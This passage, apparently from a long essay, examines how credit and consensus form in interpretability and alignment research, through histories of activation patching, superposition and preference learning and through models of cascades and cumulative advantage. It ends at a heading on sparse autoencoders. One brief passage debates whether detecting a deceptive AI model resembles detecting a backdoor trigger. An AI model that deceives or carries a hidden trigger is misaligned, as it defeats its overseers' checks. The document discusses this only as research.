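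Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace research on the internals of language models to about 2016, when computational linguists began examining what neural networks learn about grammar. They trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activity. They also studied which words a model attended to and looked for single neurons that responded to sentiment or syntax. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which quickly became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. By 2020 the ACL's main conference had a track for the subject.

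The term "mechanistic interpretability" came from research on images. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, first used it publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of web articles that began in March 2020. He wanted to distinguish his approach from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect how a network classifies a picture. Many researchers had come to distrust these maps. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider the approach new and important in computer vision. But several people involved moved to Anthropic and in 2021 turned to language models, which linguists were already studying with similar aims and methods.

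Many of the researchers who followed the linguists came from outside linguistics, and some from outside machine learning. They often joined because they feared that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in alignment opposed formal publication because they thought it would help others build dangerous systems. The newcomers may have assumed that linguists stayed off the forums for lack of interest, but many linguists did not know the alignment community existed. Popular guides and tutorials often dated the start of language model interpretability to 2021 or 2022.

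Prominent accounts still focus on the newer community. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives Olah the leading part in a brief history of the field, but acknowledges that his view reflects what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Even *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), which comes from the linguists' side, starts its list of mechanistic work with Olah's 2020 article, though it has a separate heading for earlier research on what models represent.

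Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community, and much of their evidence that its members felt overlooked comes from social media posts. In one, Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was the time of year when people reinvent probing. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that a 2023 paper ignored about five years of related research. These posts don't show how often the newer community failed to cite earlier work. Their account of the activation patching technique is easier to verify.

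### How activation patching changed hands

Activation patching tests whether a particular part of a network contributes to an answer. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". A researcher records the model's internal activity on that prompt, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in the city of". During this run, the researcher replaces the activity of one component with its recorded value from the first prompt. If the model now leans towards "Paris", the component probably carries information about the landmark. One common measure of its contribution is

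*R* = (*p*′ − *p*₀) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀),

where *p*₁ is the probability of "Paris" on the first prompt, *p*₀ its probability on the second and *p*′ its probability on the second after the replacement. If these are 0.80, 0.02 and 0.41, *R* is 0.5, so the component restores half of the difference.

In 2022, Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher who now works at Google DeepMind, published *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer*. The guide was meant to become a canonical source, and many newcomers used it. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, it credited activation patching to a 2022 paper by Kevin Meng and colleagues on finding and editing facts in a language model. But Jesse Vig and colleagues, studying gender bias, had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020, and so had Atticus Geiger and colleagues. The guide also classed patching as mechanistic interpretability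 but placed Meng's paper, which relied on it, outside the field.

Merton called this kind of mistake the palimpsestic syndrome, in which people credit an idea to the recent author from whom they learned it and so obscure the earlier one. Readers can make this mistake without deferring to status. The credit also didn't go to a lab in this case, since Meng's team worked mainly at universities. Belinkov co-authored both Vig's paper and Meng's.

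Specialists, including Nanda himself, soon corrected the attribution. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), he and Fred Zhang described patching as a variant of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. They cited Vig's paper and an earlier one by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and credited Meng's team only with a version that corrupts the prompt with random noise. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), which Nanda wrote with Stefan Heimersheim, gives four other names for the technique and puts Vig's paper first in its list of examples. A general text, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), also traces the method to Vig.

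People missed the connection partly because the technique had several names. Geiger's group called its version an interchange intervention, so a newcomer searching for "activation patching" would not have found it. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the group proposed treating the two terms as synonyms but noted that other researchers also use "activation patching" for different operations. This loose usage complicates any claim to priority. Heimersheim and Nanda's list of variants includes a 2019 paper, so even 2020 may be too late a starting date if every version counts.

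When researchers lose track of a method's origins, they can also lose what its inventors knew about it. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) went back to causal mediation analysis to derive what patching measures, and found that the usual estimate for one component also includes interactions with others. As a result, some components in a well-known example from the language model GPT-2 looked more important than they were, and others did not show up at all. Researchers might not have spotted the problem sooner even if they had all read Vig's paper, since those who knew about the connection to mediation analysis had used similar estimates.

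### Casper's charge of renaming

In 2023 Stephen Casper, who posts on LessWrong as scasper, accused interpretability researchers in AI safety of reinventing or renaming several lines of work. He had heard members of the community advise beginners to start projects without reading much of the literature. His most detailed example was about polysemanticity and superposition, terms that Olah and his colleagues had made popular.

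A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Casper pointed out that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had described the "entanglement" of representations across neurons in 2012, and that a large literature on separating them had followed. In 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used "polysemous" for words with several meanings and "superposition" for the lists of numbers that represent those words in a model. Yet Olah's 2020 article mentioned entanglement only once, without a citation.

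A small example shows how far the terms overlap. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents two features, redness and roundness. Redness raises both neurons, while roundness raises the first and lowers the second. Each neuron responds to both features, so the neurons are polysemantic and the features are entangled. But half the sum of the two neurons gives the redness, and half the difference gives the roundness. The network doesn't need superposition because it has as many neurons as features. If the network also has to represent size, two neurons can't hold three independent values exactly, so it can represent all three only by letting them interfere. This does little harm if the features rarely occur together.

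Entanglement is therefore close to polysemanticity, but superposition is a narrower idea. Arora's paper came closer to anticipating superposition, since it described a word's representation as roughly a weighted sum of the representations of its meanings. Casper was right that the two communities were studying overlapping problems under different names, but equating the terms went too far.

Several replies made similar objections to Casper's other comparisons. He argued that explaining a network's mechanisms requires something like program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to meet a specification, and that this field already had textbooks. One commenter thought the connection plausible but far from obvious, and too loose to support a charge of reinvention. Another disputed Casper's claim that detecting a deceptive model is nearly the same problem as detecting a hidden trigger planted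 in a model's training data. A model can deceive without behaving very differently from an honest one.

Other commenters questioned whether repeating work under a new name was bad. One said that academics always complain that others don't cite their favourite papers, and asked Casper for an earlier paper that made the same points with similar experiments. Another argued that a new framing can lead people to conclusions they could have drawn from existing knowledge but hadn't.

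Casper accepted that reframing can be productive, but here he saw "generational confusion and insularity". He objected more to needless isolation from the work on entanglement, which had already produced useful methods, than to missing citations. He conceded that Olah's team seemed to know that literature and that a later paper from the group discussed it much more thoroughly. He did not cite an earlier study that closely matched the team's experiments, so his evidence better supports the claim that the team gave earlier work too little acknowledgement than the claim that earlier researchers lost credit for being first.

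### Learning from human preferences

The best-known method for training chatbots uses human judgments of which of two responses is better. It grew out of research on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. Designers usually have to write down that reward, but many goals are hard to express in a formula. Researchers were trying to learn rewards from people well before the labs took up the problem.

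In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas described a system in which a person trains an agent to play Tetris by signalling approval or disapproval. At a European machine learning conference in 2011, two groups independently presented methods that replaced numerical rewards with comparisons. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, in France, had an expert compare demonstrations of an agent's behaviour and used the answers to choose what to demonstrate next. A group in Germany that included Johannes Fürnkranz and Eyke Hüllermeier built a system that learned which actions were preferable in a given situation. The two methods come close to what Merton called a multiple discovery, although their algorithms differed. In 2012 Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli at Oregon State University presented a system that learned from comparisons of short stretches of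 behaviour.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, combined such comparisons with large neural networks. A person watches two video clips of an agent, each a second or two long, and chooses the better one. One network learns to predict a reward that explains the choices, and another learns to act so as to earn it, producing new clips for the person to compare. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the total predicted rewards for the clips, the method assumes that the person prefers the first with probability

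*P* = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)).

If the totals are 2 and 1, for example, *P* is about 0.73. The formula follows a paired-comparison model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and the 2017 paper cites their work.

Christiano's team also acknowledged that it built on the research on agents. It listed about ten earlier papers on learning from ratings or rankings, and wrote that its algorithm followed the same basic approach that Akrour's group had used in its later work. That work had used small problems and assumed that the reward was a simple weighted sum of features chosen by hand. Christiano's team instead trained agents to play Atari games from screen images and to control simulated robots with many joints. People had to judge less than 1 percent of the agent's experience. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person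 less than an hour.

Later writers have often traced the technique to Christiano's 2017 paper. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the much-cited 2022 paper from OpenAI, describes the technique as originally developed for simulated robots and Atari games, and cites the 2017 paper and a follow-up. That is accurate for the version with deep networks but leaves out the earlier research on preferences. The 2017 paper has thousands of citations, while the main papers it built on have hundreds.

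The labs' names may not explain the gap in citations. The 2017 paper made a substantial advance, since a neural network that predicts rewards is much more useful for training a chatbot than a weighted sum of hand-picked features. Most of the citations came after the method had proved useful for language models, which neither Akrour's group nor Christiano's had tried it on in those papers. The labs may have gained an undeserved advantage from readers who assumed that the 2017 paper invented the whole approach, but citation counts can't show how many did.

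### Sources that disappear

An idea can become so widely known that people stop citing its source, which Merton called obliteration by incorporation. He considered it a mark of success, though an awkward one in a system that rewards people mainly with recognition. Few physicists cite Newton when they use his laws, but the laws still carry his name.

Learning from human preferences seems to be going the same way. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite papers from 2022 and 2024 when they mention training models on human feedback for safety. These are reasonable examples of the safety version, and a survey of interpretability doesn't need to give the full history of another technique. But a reader who follows the references will reach Christiano's paper only through later ones, and Akrour's only after that. Bradley and Terry have fared better than Akrour,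 Fürnkranz and the others because researchers still call the formula the Bradley–Terry model.

Obliteration can also affect famous authors, so a fall in citations to an older paper is weak evidence of a status effect. Citation counts may one day understate the influence of Christiano's paper, as they now understate that of its predecessors. The evidence would be stronger if writers kept citing the lab that popularised an idea and dropped only its earlier, less prominent source. The history of work on human preferences partly fits this pattern, although people ordinarily cite the version they used. Activation patching fits it less well, since specialists restored credit to Vig and Geiger within about two years.

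### Distance between communities

Some of the work that drew these complaints came from outside the labs. Casper and one of his commenters mentioned causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of a network developed by researchers at the non-profit Redwood Research. The commenter thought the method resembled research by Geiger and his colleagues. One of its developers replied that the team had known about that research and considered its own method importantly different, but had forgotten to cite the earlier work. Casper also criticised a paper by academics at Berkeley for presenting a way of detecting false statements without connecting it to existing research on probes. The paper that Belinkov complained about came from a group including Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit.

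A lab's name can't explain omissions that non-profits and universities also made. Distance between the communities better explains many of them. Machine learning researchers also paid much more attention to images than to language. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at a leading machine learning conference in 2020 cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. The ACL's restrictions on posting preprints around the time of submission, since dropped, discouraged researchers used to publishing online at once. The neglect was partly mutual, and according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) most of the linguists were unaware of the mechanistic research at first.

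Distance can still lead to cumulative advantage. When a guide omits an older paper, newcomers who learn from the guide are less likely to cite that paper, so the next guide has less reason to include it. The papers in the first guide keep gaining citations, even if its author chose them only because they were familiar. Since many of the familiar papers came from OpenAI and Anthropic, those labs could benefit even if nobody preferred their work because of their names.

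The labs may have had a further advantage in setting the agenda. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that the newer community often takes up whatever Anthropic publishes. Their example is sparse autoencoders, which more than one group developed independently, and they note that computational linguists had long worked on similar methods. *Methodological disaster zone*, a satirical verse on a Stanford website, makes the same complaint about SPINE, a 2018 method from computational linguistics. Anthropic's papers did, however, apply the idea to the internal activity of much larger models, which weakens the complaint as evidence of a status effect.

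### Why the older field took the newer name

Despite these complaints, many computational linguists have begun to call their own work mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this largely to the money and interest that the newer community brought. Charities connected with effective altruism had granted millions of dollars for research on the subject. When Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, asked prospective PhD students what excited them most, they overwhelmingly answered mechanistic interpretability. Supervisors who wanted students or funding had good reason to use the term, even if they thought it described nothing new. Using it also signalled that they were following the newer community's work.

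The term "mechanistic interpretability" was vague enough to allow this. Its strictest sense requires a causal account of the steps inside a network, which some of the linguists' earlier studies provided and many newer studies do not. Its loosest sense covers all research on interpreting AI models. Andreas suggested that the main difference between mechanistic and other interpretability seemed to be whom the authors knew.

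The change is visible in a title from Geiger's group, which released *Causal Abstraction* in January 2023 with a subtitle about faithful model interpretation and later changed the subtitle to "A Theoretical Foundation for Mechanistic Interpretability". Researchers from both sides have also started writing together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) was written by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, including Casper, staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and researchers from non-profits and universities. However, *Unboxing the Black Box* reports that academics have not broadly taken up the term, though it gives no count.

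Saphra and Wiegreffe worried that a shared name would make the two communities look united while they kept duplicating each other's work. The name could also lead newcomers to credit the people who coined it with everything it now covers. But it has given some older work a place in the field's history. Barez and colleagues, who include Saphra, count studies of neural networks from the 1980s and 1990s as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, alongside the Circuits thread and the linguists' research on probes.

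## How can cumulative advantage look like agreement on the evidence?

When most researchers in a field work on the same approach, an outsider may reasonably conclude that the evidence favours it. That inference is strong if each researcher weighed the evidence independently, but much weaker if newcomers chose the approach because it was already popular, copied one another's choices, or saw more positive results for it only because more people were working on it. A small early lead can set off any of these processes, even if everyone is honest and careful.

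### Newcomers who join the larger group

Suppose two alignment research programmes are equally promising and start with one researcher each. Newcomers arrive one at a time, and the probability that a newcomer joins a programme equals its current share of the researchers. This can happen without imitation if every researcher can supervise newcomers, because the larger programme then has more places to offer.

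The first newcomer is equally likely to join either programme. If she joins programme A, it has two of the three researchers, so the next newcomer joins A with probability 2/3. If he does, the third joins A with probability 3/4. The chance that all three join A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4. Exactly two can join A in three orders, each with probability 1/12, for a total of 1/4. By symmetry, the chance that exactly one joins A and the chance that none does are also 1/4 each. So A is equally likely to end up with one, two, three or four of the five researchers.

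The pattern holds for any number of newcomers. Any particular order in which *k* of *n* newcomers join A has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!. There are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such orders, so the probability that exactly *k* join A is 1/(*n* + 1) for every *k*. In a large field, A's final share is therefore equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The chance that one programme ends with more than 80 percent of the researchers is 40 percent, 20 percent for each programme. If 100 newcomers had each chosen by coin toss instead, the chance of a result that lopsided would be less than one in a billion.

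The shares also settle down, which makes the outcome look like a considered judgment, even though nobody in this example knew anything about which programme was better. The first newcomer raises one programme's share from 50 to 67 percent, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If A has nine of the first twelve researchers, the chance that it ends up smaller is only about 3 percent.

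Mathematicians call this process the Pólya urn. It works like drawing a ball at random from an urn of red and black balls, then putting it back with another of the same colour. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price adapted it to publications and citations in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976). In Pólya's version, drawing black, which stands for failure, makes black more likely next time. Price compared this to the second half of Merton's verse, in which those who have little lose even that. He thought failure in science was often a non-event, since a scientist who publishes nothing this month is no less likely to publish next month. His version therefore adds red balls when red is drawn and leaves the urn unchanged when black is drawn.

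Price's simplest example can be applied to 1,000 equally good papers. Each starts with a 1/2 chance of getting a citation. A paper with *n* citations has a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of getting another, and its count stops at the first failure. On average, 500 papers get no citations, 100 get at least nine and 10 get at least 99. Price showed that such a rule yields roughly the inverse-square pattern that Lotka had found in scientists' output. Large differences in quality could also produce this pattern, or any other lopsided distribution.

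### A better programme, or a bigger advantage to size

If one programme is better and newcomers can tell, it eventually attracts almost everyone, but this can take a long time. Suppose each researcher in the better programme attracts newcomers at a rate 10 percent higher than each researcher in the other. On a simple approximation that treats growth as continuous, the worse programme would still be larger in about 35 percent of cases after a thousand people had joined.

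A programme's size can also attract newcomers more than proportionally. Suppose each newcomer joins a programme with probability proportional to the square of its size. A programme that leads by two researchers to one then has an 80 percent chance of getting the next newcomer, compared with 67 percent under the proportional rule. At three to one, its chance is 90 percent. Once the first newcomer has chosen, there is a 54 percent chance that nobody ever joins the other programme.

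The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) how such a lead can become permanent when a technology improves as more people adopt it. Research methods often improve in this way, because early users write the software, find the pitfalls and train the people who later review the papers.

Suppose that working on method A is worth 10 points plus one for each person already using it, while method B is worth 8 points plus three for each user. The first researcher chooses A, because 10 is more than 8. A is then worth 11, so the second researcher also chooses it, and so does everyone after that. The twenty-first researcher gets 30 points from A and would get only 8 from B. If the first twenty had chosen B, the twenty-first would get 68 points from it. Everyone has made the best choice available at the time, and the field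 is much worse off than it could have been.

Chance plays no part in this example. Arthur included it in an earlier version of the work, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), where two kinds of people arrive in random order. Suppose half of them value A five points more than B, the other half value B five points more than A, and each existing user of a method adds one point to its value. People follow their own preferences until one method leads by more than five users. After that, even those who naturally prefer the other method choose the leader. A lead that large takes 36 newcomers on average to develop, and either method is equally likely to gain it.

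If a surveyor then asked everyone which method was better to work on, they would all correctly name the winner. But they would be comparing the methods after very unequal investment, so their agreement would not show that the winner had more potential.

### The same songs in eight separate worlds

A real field has only one history, so nobody can rerun it to see whether a different programme would have won. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this problem with a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

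Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in each world. In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in a random arrangement. In the second, each world's list ran from the most to the least downloaded.

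In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that couldn't see the download counts. Inequality was greater when the site ranked the songs. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group that couldn't see the counts. Songs that were popular in that group seldom did badly in any world, and unpopular ones seldom did well, but almost any other result was possible.

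Someone who saw only one of these worlds would have found clear hits and might have explained afterwards why they deserved to succeed. Salganik and colleagues pointed out that the more people knew about one another's choices, the more they seemed to agree in their tastes, but the harder it became to predict which songs they would agree on.

The experiment measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who chose independently, which makes sense for music because there is no other standard to check against. A research method can fail a test however popular it is, so research should correct some mistakes that a music chart wouldn't. But participants visited only once and had little at stake, whereas a researcher who joins the unpopular programme may struggle to find a job. LessWrong's ranked front page is also closer to the second experiment, which had stronger effects.

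A trial with scientific papers suggests that promotion can have a lasting effect on citations without that effect compounding. Gorelik (2026), in *From Quality to Visibility*, reports that Kudlow and colleagues randomly chose which of 3,200 articles to promote on a recommendation network. After 36 months, the promoted articles had 28 percent more citations on average, a smaller lead than at first. If articles gained citations in proportion to those they already had, the percentage lead should on average have stayed the same. Gorelik's review hasn't been peer reviewed, and he develops a service that promotes academics' work, so his account of the trial needs checking against the original.

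### Following other people's choices

People can also converge because they treat one another's decisions as evidence. In an information cascade, earlier choices outweigh each person's own evidence, so everyone makes the same choice regardless of that evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often this leads a group to the wrong choice.

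Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to adopt a method that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each examines it privately and reaches the right verdict 70 percent of the time. Each can see earlier researchers' decisions but not their findings. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin. A later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), describes three such people, Ann, Bob and Carol.

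Ann has only her own verdict, so she follows it. If she adopts the method, Bob knows that she judged it good. If he also judges it good, he adopts it. If he judges it bad, the two verdicts cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose that both have adopted the method but Carol judges it bad. The chance of two adoptions was 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595 if the method is good and 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195 if it is bad. The adoptions favour a good method by about 3 to 1, while her own verdict favours a bad one by 7 to 3. Together they give a 57 percent chance that the method is good, so Carol adopts it against her own judgment.

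The next person, Dan, sees three adoptions but knows that Carol would have adopted the method whatever she found. He therefore learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was in. He adopts the method too, and so does everyone after him. A thousand people may end up using it because of two decisions, one of which may have been a coin toss.

If the method is bad, the first two people both adopt it with probability 0.195 and both reject it with probability 0.595. With probability 0.21 they disagree, and the next person starts afresh. The chance that the group eventually settles on the bad method is therefore 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595), or about 25 percent. The chance of wrongly rejecting a good method is the same. For researchers who are right with probability *p*, the general formula is

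*P*(wrong) = (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²)).

The group would do far better if its members wrote down their verdicts before seeing anyone else's and then took a vote:

| How the group decides | Chance of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| One researcher alone | 30% |
| A long sequence of researchers who see earlier decisions | 25% |
| Majority of 11 private verdicts | 8% |
| Majority of 101 private verdicts | about 0.001% |

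Each researcher has the same information in every row. In the sequence, most of that information goes unused because people who follow the crowd don't reveal what they found. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently reached a similar result for people choosing among many options.

A respected leader can make matters worse. Suppose Ann is known to be right 71 percent of the time and everyone else 70 percent. Bob should then follow Ann even when he disagrees with her, and so should everyone after him. The whole group relies on Ann's verdict and is wrong 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent when everyone, including Ann, is right 70 percent of the time. As a traditional remedy, Bikhchandani and colleagues mention the Talmud's rule that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, so that junior judges could not defer to their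 elders.

Bikhchandani and colleagues expected scientific theories to spread in this way too, because even physicists can carefully examine the evidence for only a few of them. They therefore predicted that a theory's adoption would depend on the reputation of its early supporters. A newcomer to alignment choosing a project is in a similar position, because well-known researchers' choices are easy to see, but checking whether they were right could take months.

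But researchers also publish their reasons and data. In the model, if everyone could see what earlier people found as well as what they decided, contrary findings would accumulate and the group would eventually get the right answer. Cascades also depend on people having few options. Someone who can only adopt or reject a method can't show their private doubts the way they could by stating a 57 percent probability that it will work. Joining a research programme for a year is close to a yes-or-no choice, so the model fits careers better than written arguments.

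### Why a cascade can still be right

Learning that a consensus arose from a cascade is no reason to think it false. If each researcher alone would be right 70 percent of the time, three quarters of cascades end on the right answer. Someone who learns that a thousand colleagues were copying should become much less confident, going from near certainty to about 75 percent in this example. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of the earth being round, which most people accept because everyone else does, though very few have examined the evidence.

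Most real groups fall somewhere between a cascade and a private vote. Their members think for themselves to some extent but share teachers, reading and data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. A standard formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose that *n* people estimate a quantity, such as how often a method will fail. Their errors are equally large on average, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of

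*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. If ρ is 0, every opinion counts in full, and if it is 1 the whole group counts as one person. For 100 people, a correlation of 0.1 gives about nine independent opinions, and a correlation of 0.3 gives only about three. Recruiting more people like them hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 10 in the first case. Five outsiders whose errors were truly independent would provide a better estimate than all 100 colleagues with a correlation of 0.3.

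Dividing the field into separate groups can add more independent opinions than enlarging it. If the 100 people were in two groups of 50, with a correlation of 0.3 between opinions within each group and none between the groups, they would be worth about six independent opinions instead of three.

The correlation between people's errors, ρ, is hard to estimate. People may agree because they share the same mistakes or because they are all correct, so a high rate of agreement does not establish that ρ is high. Measuring ρ requires a set of questions whose answers are known or will soon be known.

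### More researchers, more positive results

Readers who ignore reputation and popularity can still be misled if they count the studies in favour of each approach. Suppose that neither of two methods works, and that each experiment has a 5 percent chance of a false positive. If researchers run 100 experiments on the fashionable method and 10 on the other, they should expect about five positive results for the fashionable method, and the chance of at least one is over 99 percent. For the other method, that chance is only 40 percent. If researchers publish only the positive results, a reader will find several papers supporting the fashionable method and probably none supporting the other. Those papers then attract more researchers to the fashionable method, and their experiments produce more positive results.

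The best published result also improves with the number of attempts. Suppose two methods have the same average score, and individual attempts vary with a standard deviation of three points. The best of 50 attempts will typically be almost seven points above the average, but the best of five only about three and a half. A table of record scores would then show a clear lead for the method that more people tried, even though a new user should expect the same score from either.

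Readers could correct for this by comparing success rates, but only if they know about the failures. The extra work also gives them a sound reason to rely on a method, because people know far more about its strengths and limits after 100 honestly reported experiments than after 10. Some of that work will also have improved the method, as in Arthur's account.

### How citations can turn a guess into a fact

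Citations can make weak evidence look stronger even if nobody does further experiments. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one claim about inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The claim was that patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the muscles. Greenberg mapped all 242 English-language papers he could find on the subject in PubMed, a medical database, and the 675 citations between them that concerned the claim.

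Greenberg found that authors tended not to cite papers that refuted or weakened the claim. Many papers that supported it presented no data of their own and only repeated what others had written. Some authors cited a hypothesis as if it were fact. He found the same distortions in applications for government research grants, some of which used them to justify funding. The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), a publishing blog, highlighted his finding that four of the most authoritative papers came from one laboratory. Two of those four used the same data without citing each other.

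The 675 citations formed 220,553 chains of papers supporting the claim. Chains can multiply quickly even when they all lead back to one experiment. Suppose two papers cite an experiment, two later papers each cite both of those, and so on for ten generations. A review that cites the last two papers then has 1,024 routes back to the experiment, which makes the literature look dense even though it contains no more evidence than it did at the start.

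Greenberg concluded that citation can create information cascades. His study covered only one claim, which he presumably chose because its support looked doubtful, so it cannot show how common such cases are. Nor does it establish that the claim was false. But someone could easily adapt the method to alignment by picking a single claim about a technique, collecting the papers and forum posts that repeat it, and checking how many contain new data and which contrary results they leave out. The record of activation patching suggests that the search would have to include every name researchers use for the technique.

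### Independent tests against simple methods

To judge whether agreement rests on evidence, a reader can look for replications by people who did not help develop the method. A few may be enough to matter. Bikhchandani and colleagues simulated a sequence of 1,000 people who are each right 75 percent of the time. Without public evidence, the group settled on the right answer 81 percent of the time. That rose to 86 percent when an average of one independent result, no more reliable than one person's judgment, became public along the way, and to 98 percent with an average of ten.

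The replication should include simple alternatives, tuned as much as the fashionable method. This guards against the advantage a method gains when more people search for its best score. If a technique that uses far fewer resources does equally well, the number of papers on the fashionable method is a poor reason to prefer it.

A successful replication supports a result, but it doesn't show why people believed the result beforehand, since a belief that spread by copying may happen to be true. A failed replication is also ambiguous, because the replicators may have made mistakes or lacked experience with the method. In alignment, current models may also be a poor guide to more capable ones, and outsiders may lack access to a lab's model.

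### Agreement between separate groups

Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people with different mentors, employers and funders, because they are less likely to have copied one another or to share the same errors. Co-authorship records and lists of mentors in fellowship programmes would give a rough picture of who has influenced whom. Funders often appear in a paper's acknowledgements.

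Disagreement between separate groups is also informative, particularly when each group is confident and its members agree. Surgeons once routinely removed children's tonsils without controlled studies to support the practice. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, the operation was six times as common in New England as in Sweden. In 1938, rates in some parts of England were half the national average and in others three times as high, and the only explanation anyone found was that medical opinion varied. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider this a likely case of cascades, because doctors who all had good evidence should not have differed so much between regions. A visitor to any one region, however, would have found doctors who mostly agreed.

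Two groups with different funders may still not have reached their conclusions independently, because they may have read the same influential paper, relied on the same dataset or studied the same open model. Close ties between researchers are also not enough reason to discount their agreement. Researchers who discover that an approach works are likely to start collaborating, so good evidence can produce a dense network.

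### Predictions made in advance

Researchers could write down what they expect a method to achieve before the results arrive. Someone who understands why the method should work ought to predict where it will succeed and fail better than someone who adopted it because others did. If everyone records a forecast privately before any discussion, the group also keeps the information that a cascade would lose, and comparing the forecasts with the results would later give an estimate of ρ.

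It takes many predictions to distinguish insight from luck. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has a 17 percent chance of getting at least seven out of ten right, but only a 0.3 percent chance of getting at least 35 out of 50. Forecasters can also copy one another, so organisers would need to keep early forecasts hidden.

Accurate forecasts of next month's experiments do not show that a research programme will achieve its long-term aim. An experienced user might predict a method's scores very well without knowing whether those scores matter for safety. Researchers could partly address this by stating in advance which results would persuade them to abandon the programme, which is useful even if the deadline is years away.

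### Bad news from unknown researchers

A field that follows the evidence should respond to a sound negative result whoever reports it. To test this, one could collect negative results of similar quality by well-known and little-known authors, then compare how soon other researchers cite them, try to repeat them or change their plans. If only the well-known authors' results have any effect, status is part of the explanation. Citation counts alone would be misleading, since researchers may cite a critical paper in passing without changing their plans. Reviewers who don't know who wrote the papers would need to match them for quality, because the field may be right to give weaker experiments less attention.

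The reaction may also help distinguish copying from lock-in. A cascade is fragile because everyone in it relies on very little evidence. In the model, a single public result can make people consult their own findings again, even if it is less informative than one person's private judgment. Researchers who stay with a method because of its tools, colleagues and jobs are much harder to move, and may carry on for years after privately losing faith in it. Asking researchers anonymously what they believe, separately from what they work on, would help tell these cases apart.

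A field can suddenly change its mind without having started to follow the evidence. In one example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, people choose in sequence, each person's own judgment is right 90 percent of the time, and there is a 5 percent chance that the right choice changes partway through. The chance that the crowd switches sides is more than 9 percent. The crowd can switch even when the right choice has stayed the same, because the original choice rested on little evidence and the possibility of a change sends people back to their own judgment. Most such switches correct an earlier mistake, but the new consensus, like the old one, rests on only a few people's findings. A field that abandons a method as soon as a famous researcher criticises it may again be copying.

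## Was the field's turn to sparse autoencoders, and away from them, driven by evidence?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small networks that try to break a language model's internal activity into pieces that people can recognise. In 2022 the case for using them this way rested largely on an interim report by three researchers. By 2024 SAEs were among the most popular subjects in mechanistic interpretability. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team that had done much to develop them announced that it was moving on, and many others seem to have lost interest too. The episode includes similar papers from inside and outside a lab, a critic's predictions made in advance, and tests against simpler methods, so it offers more material than most episodes in alignment research for judging whether opinion followed the evidence.

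### How a sparse autoencoder works

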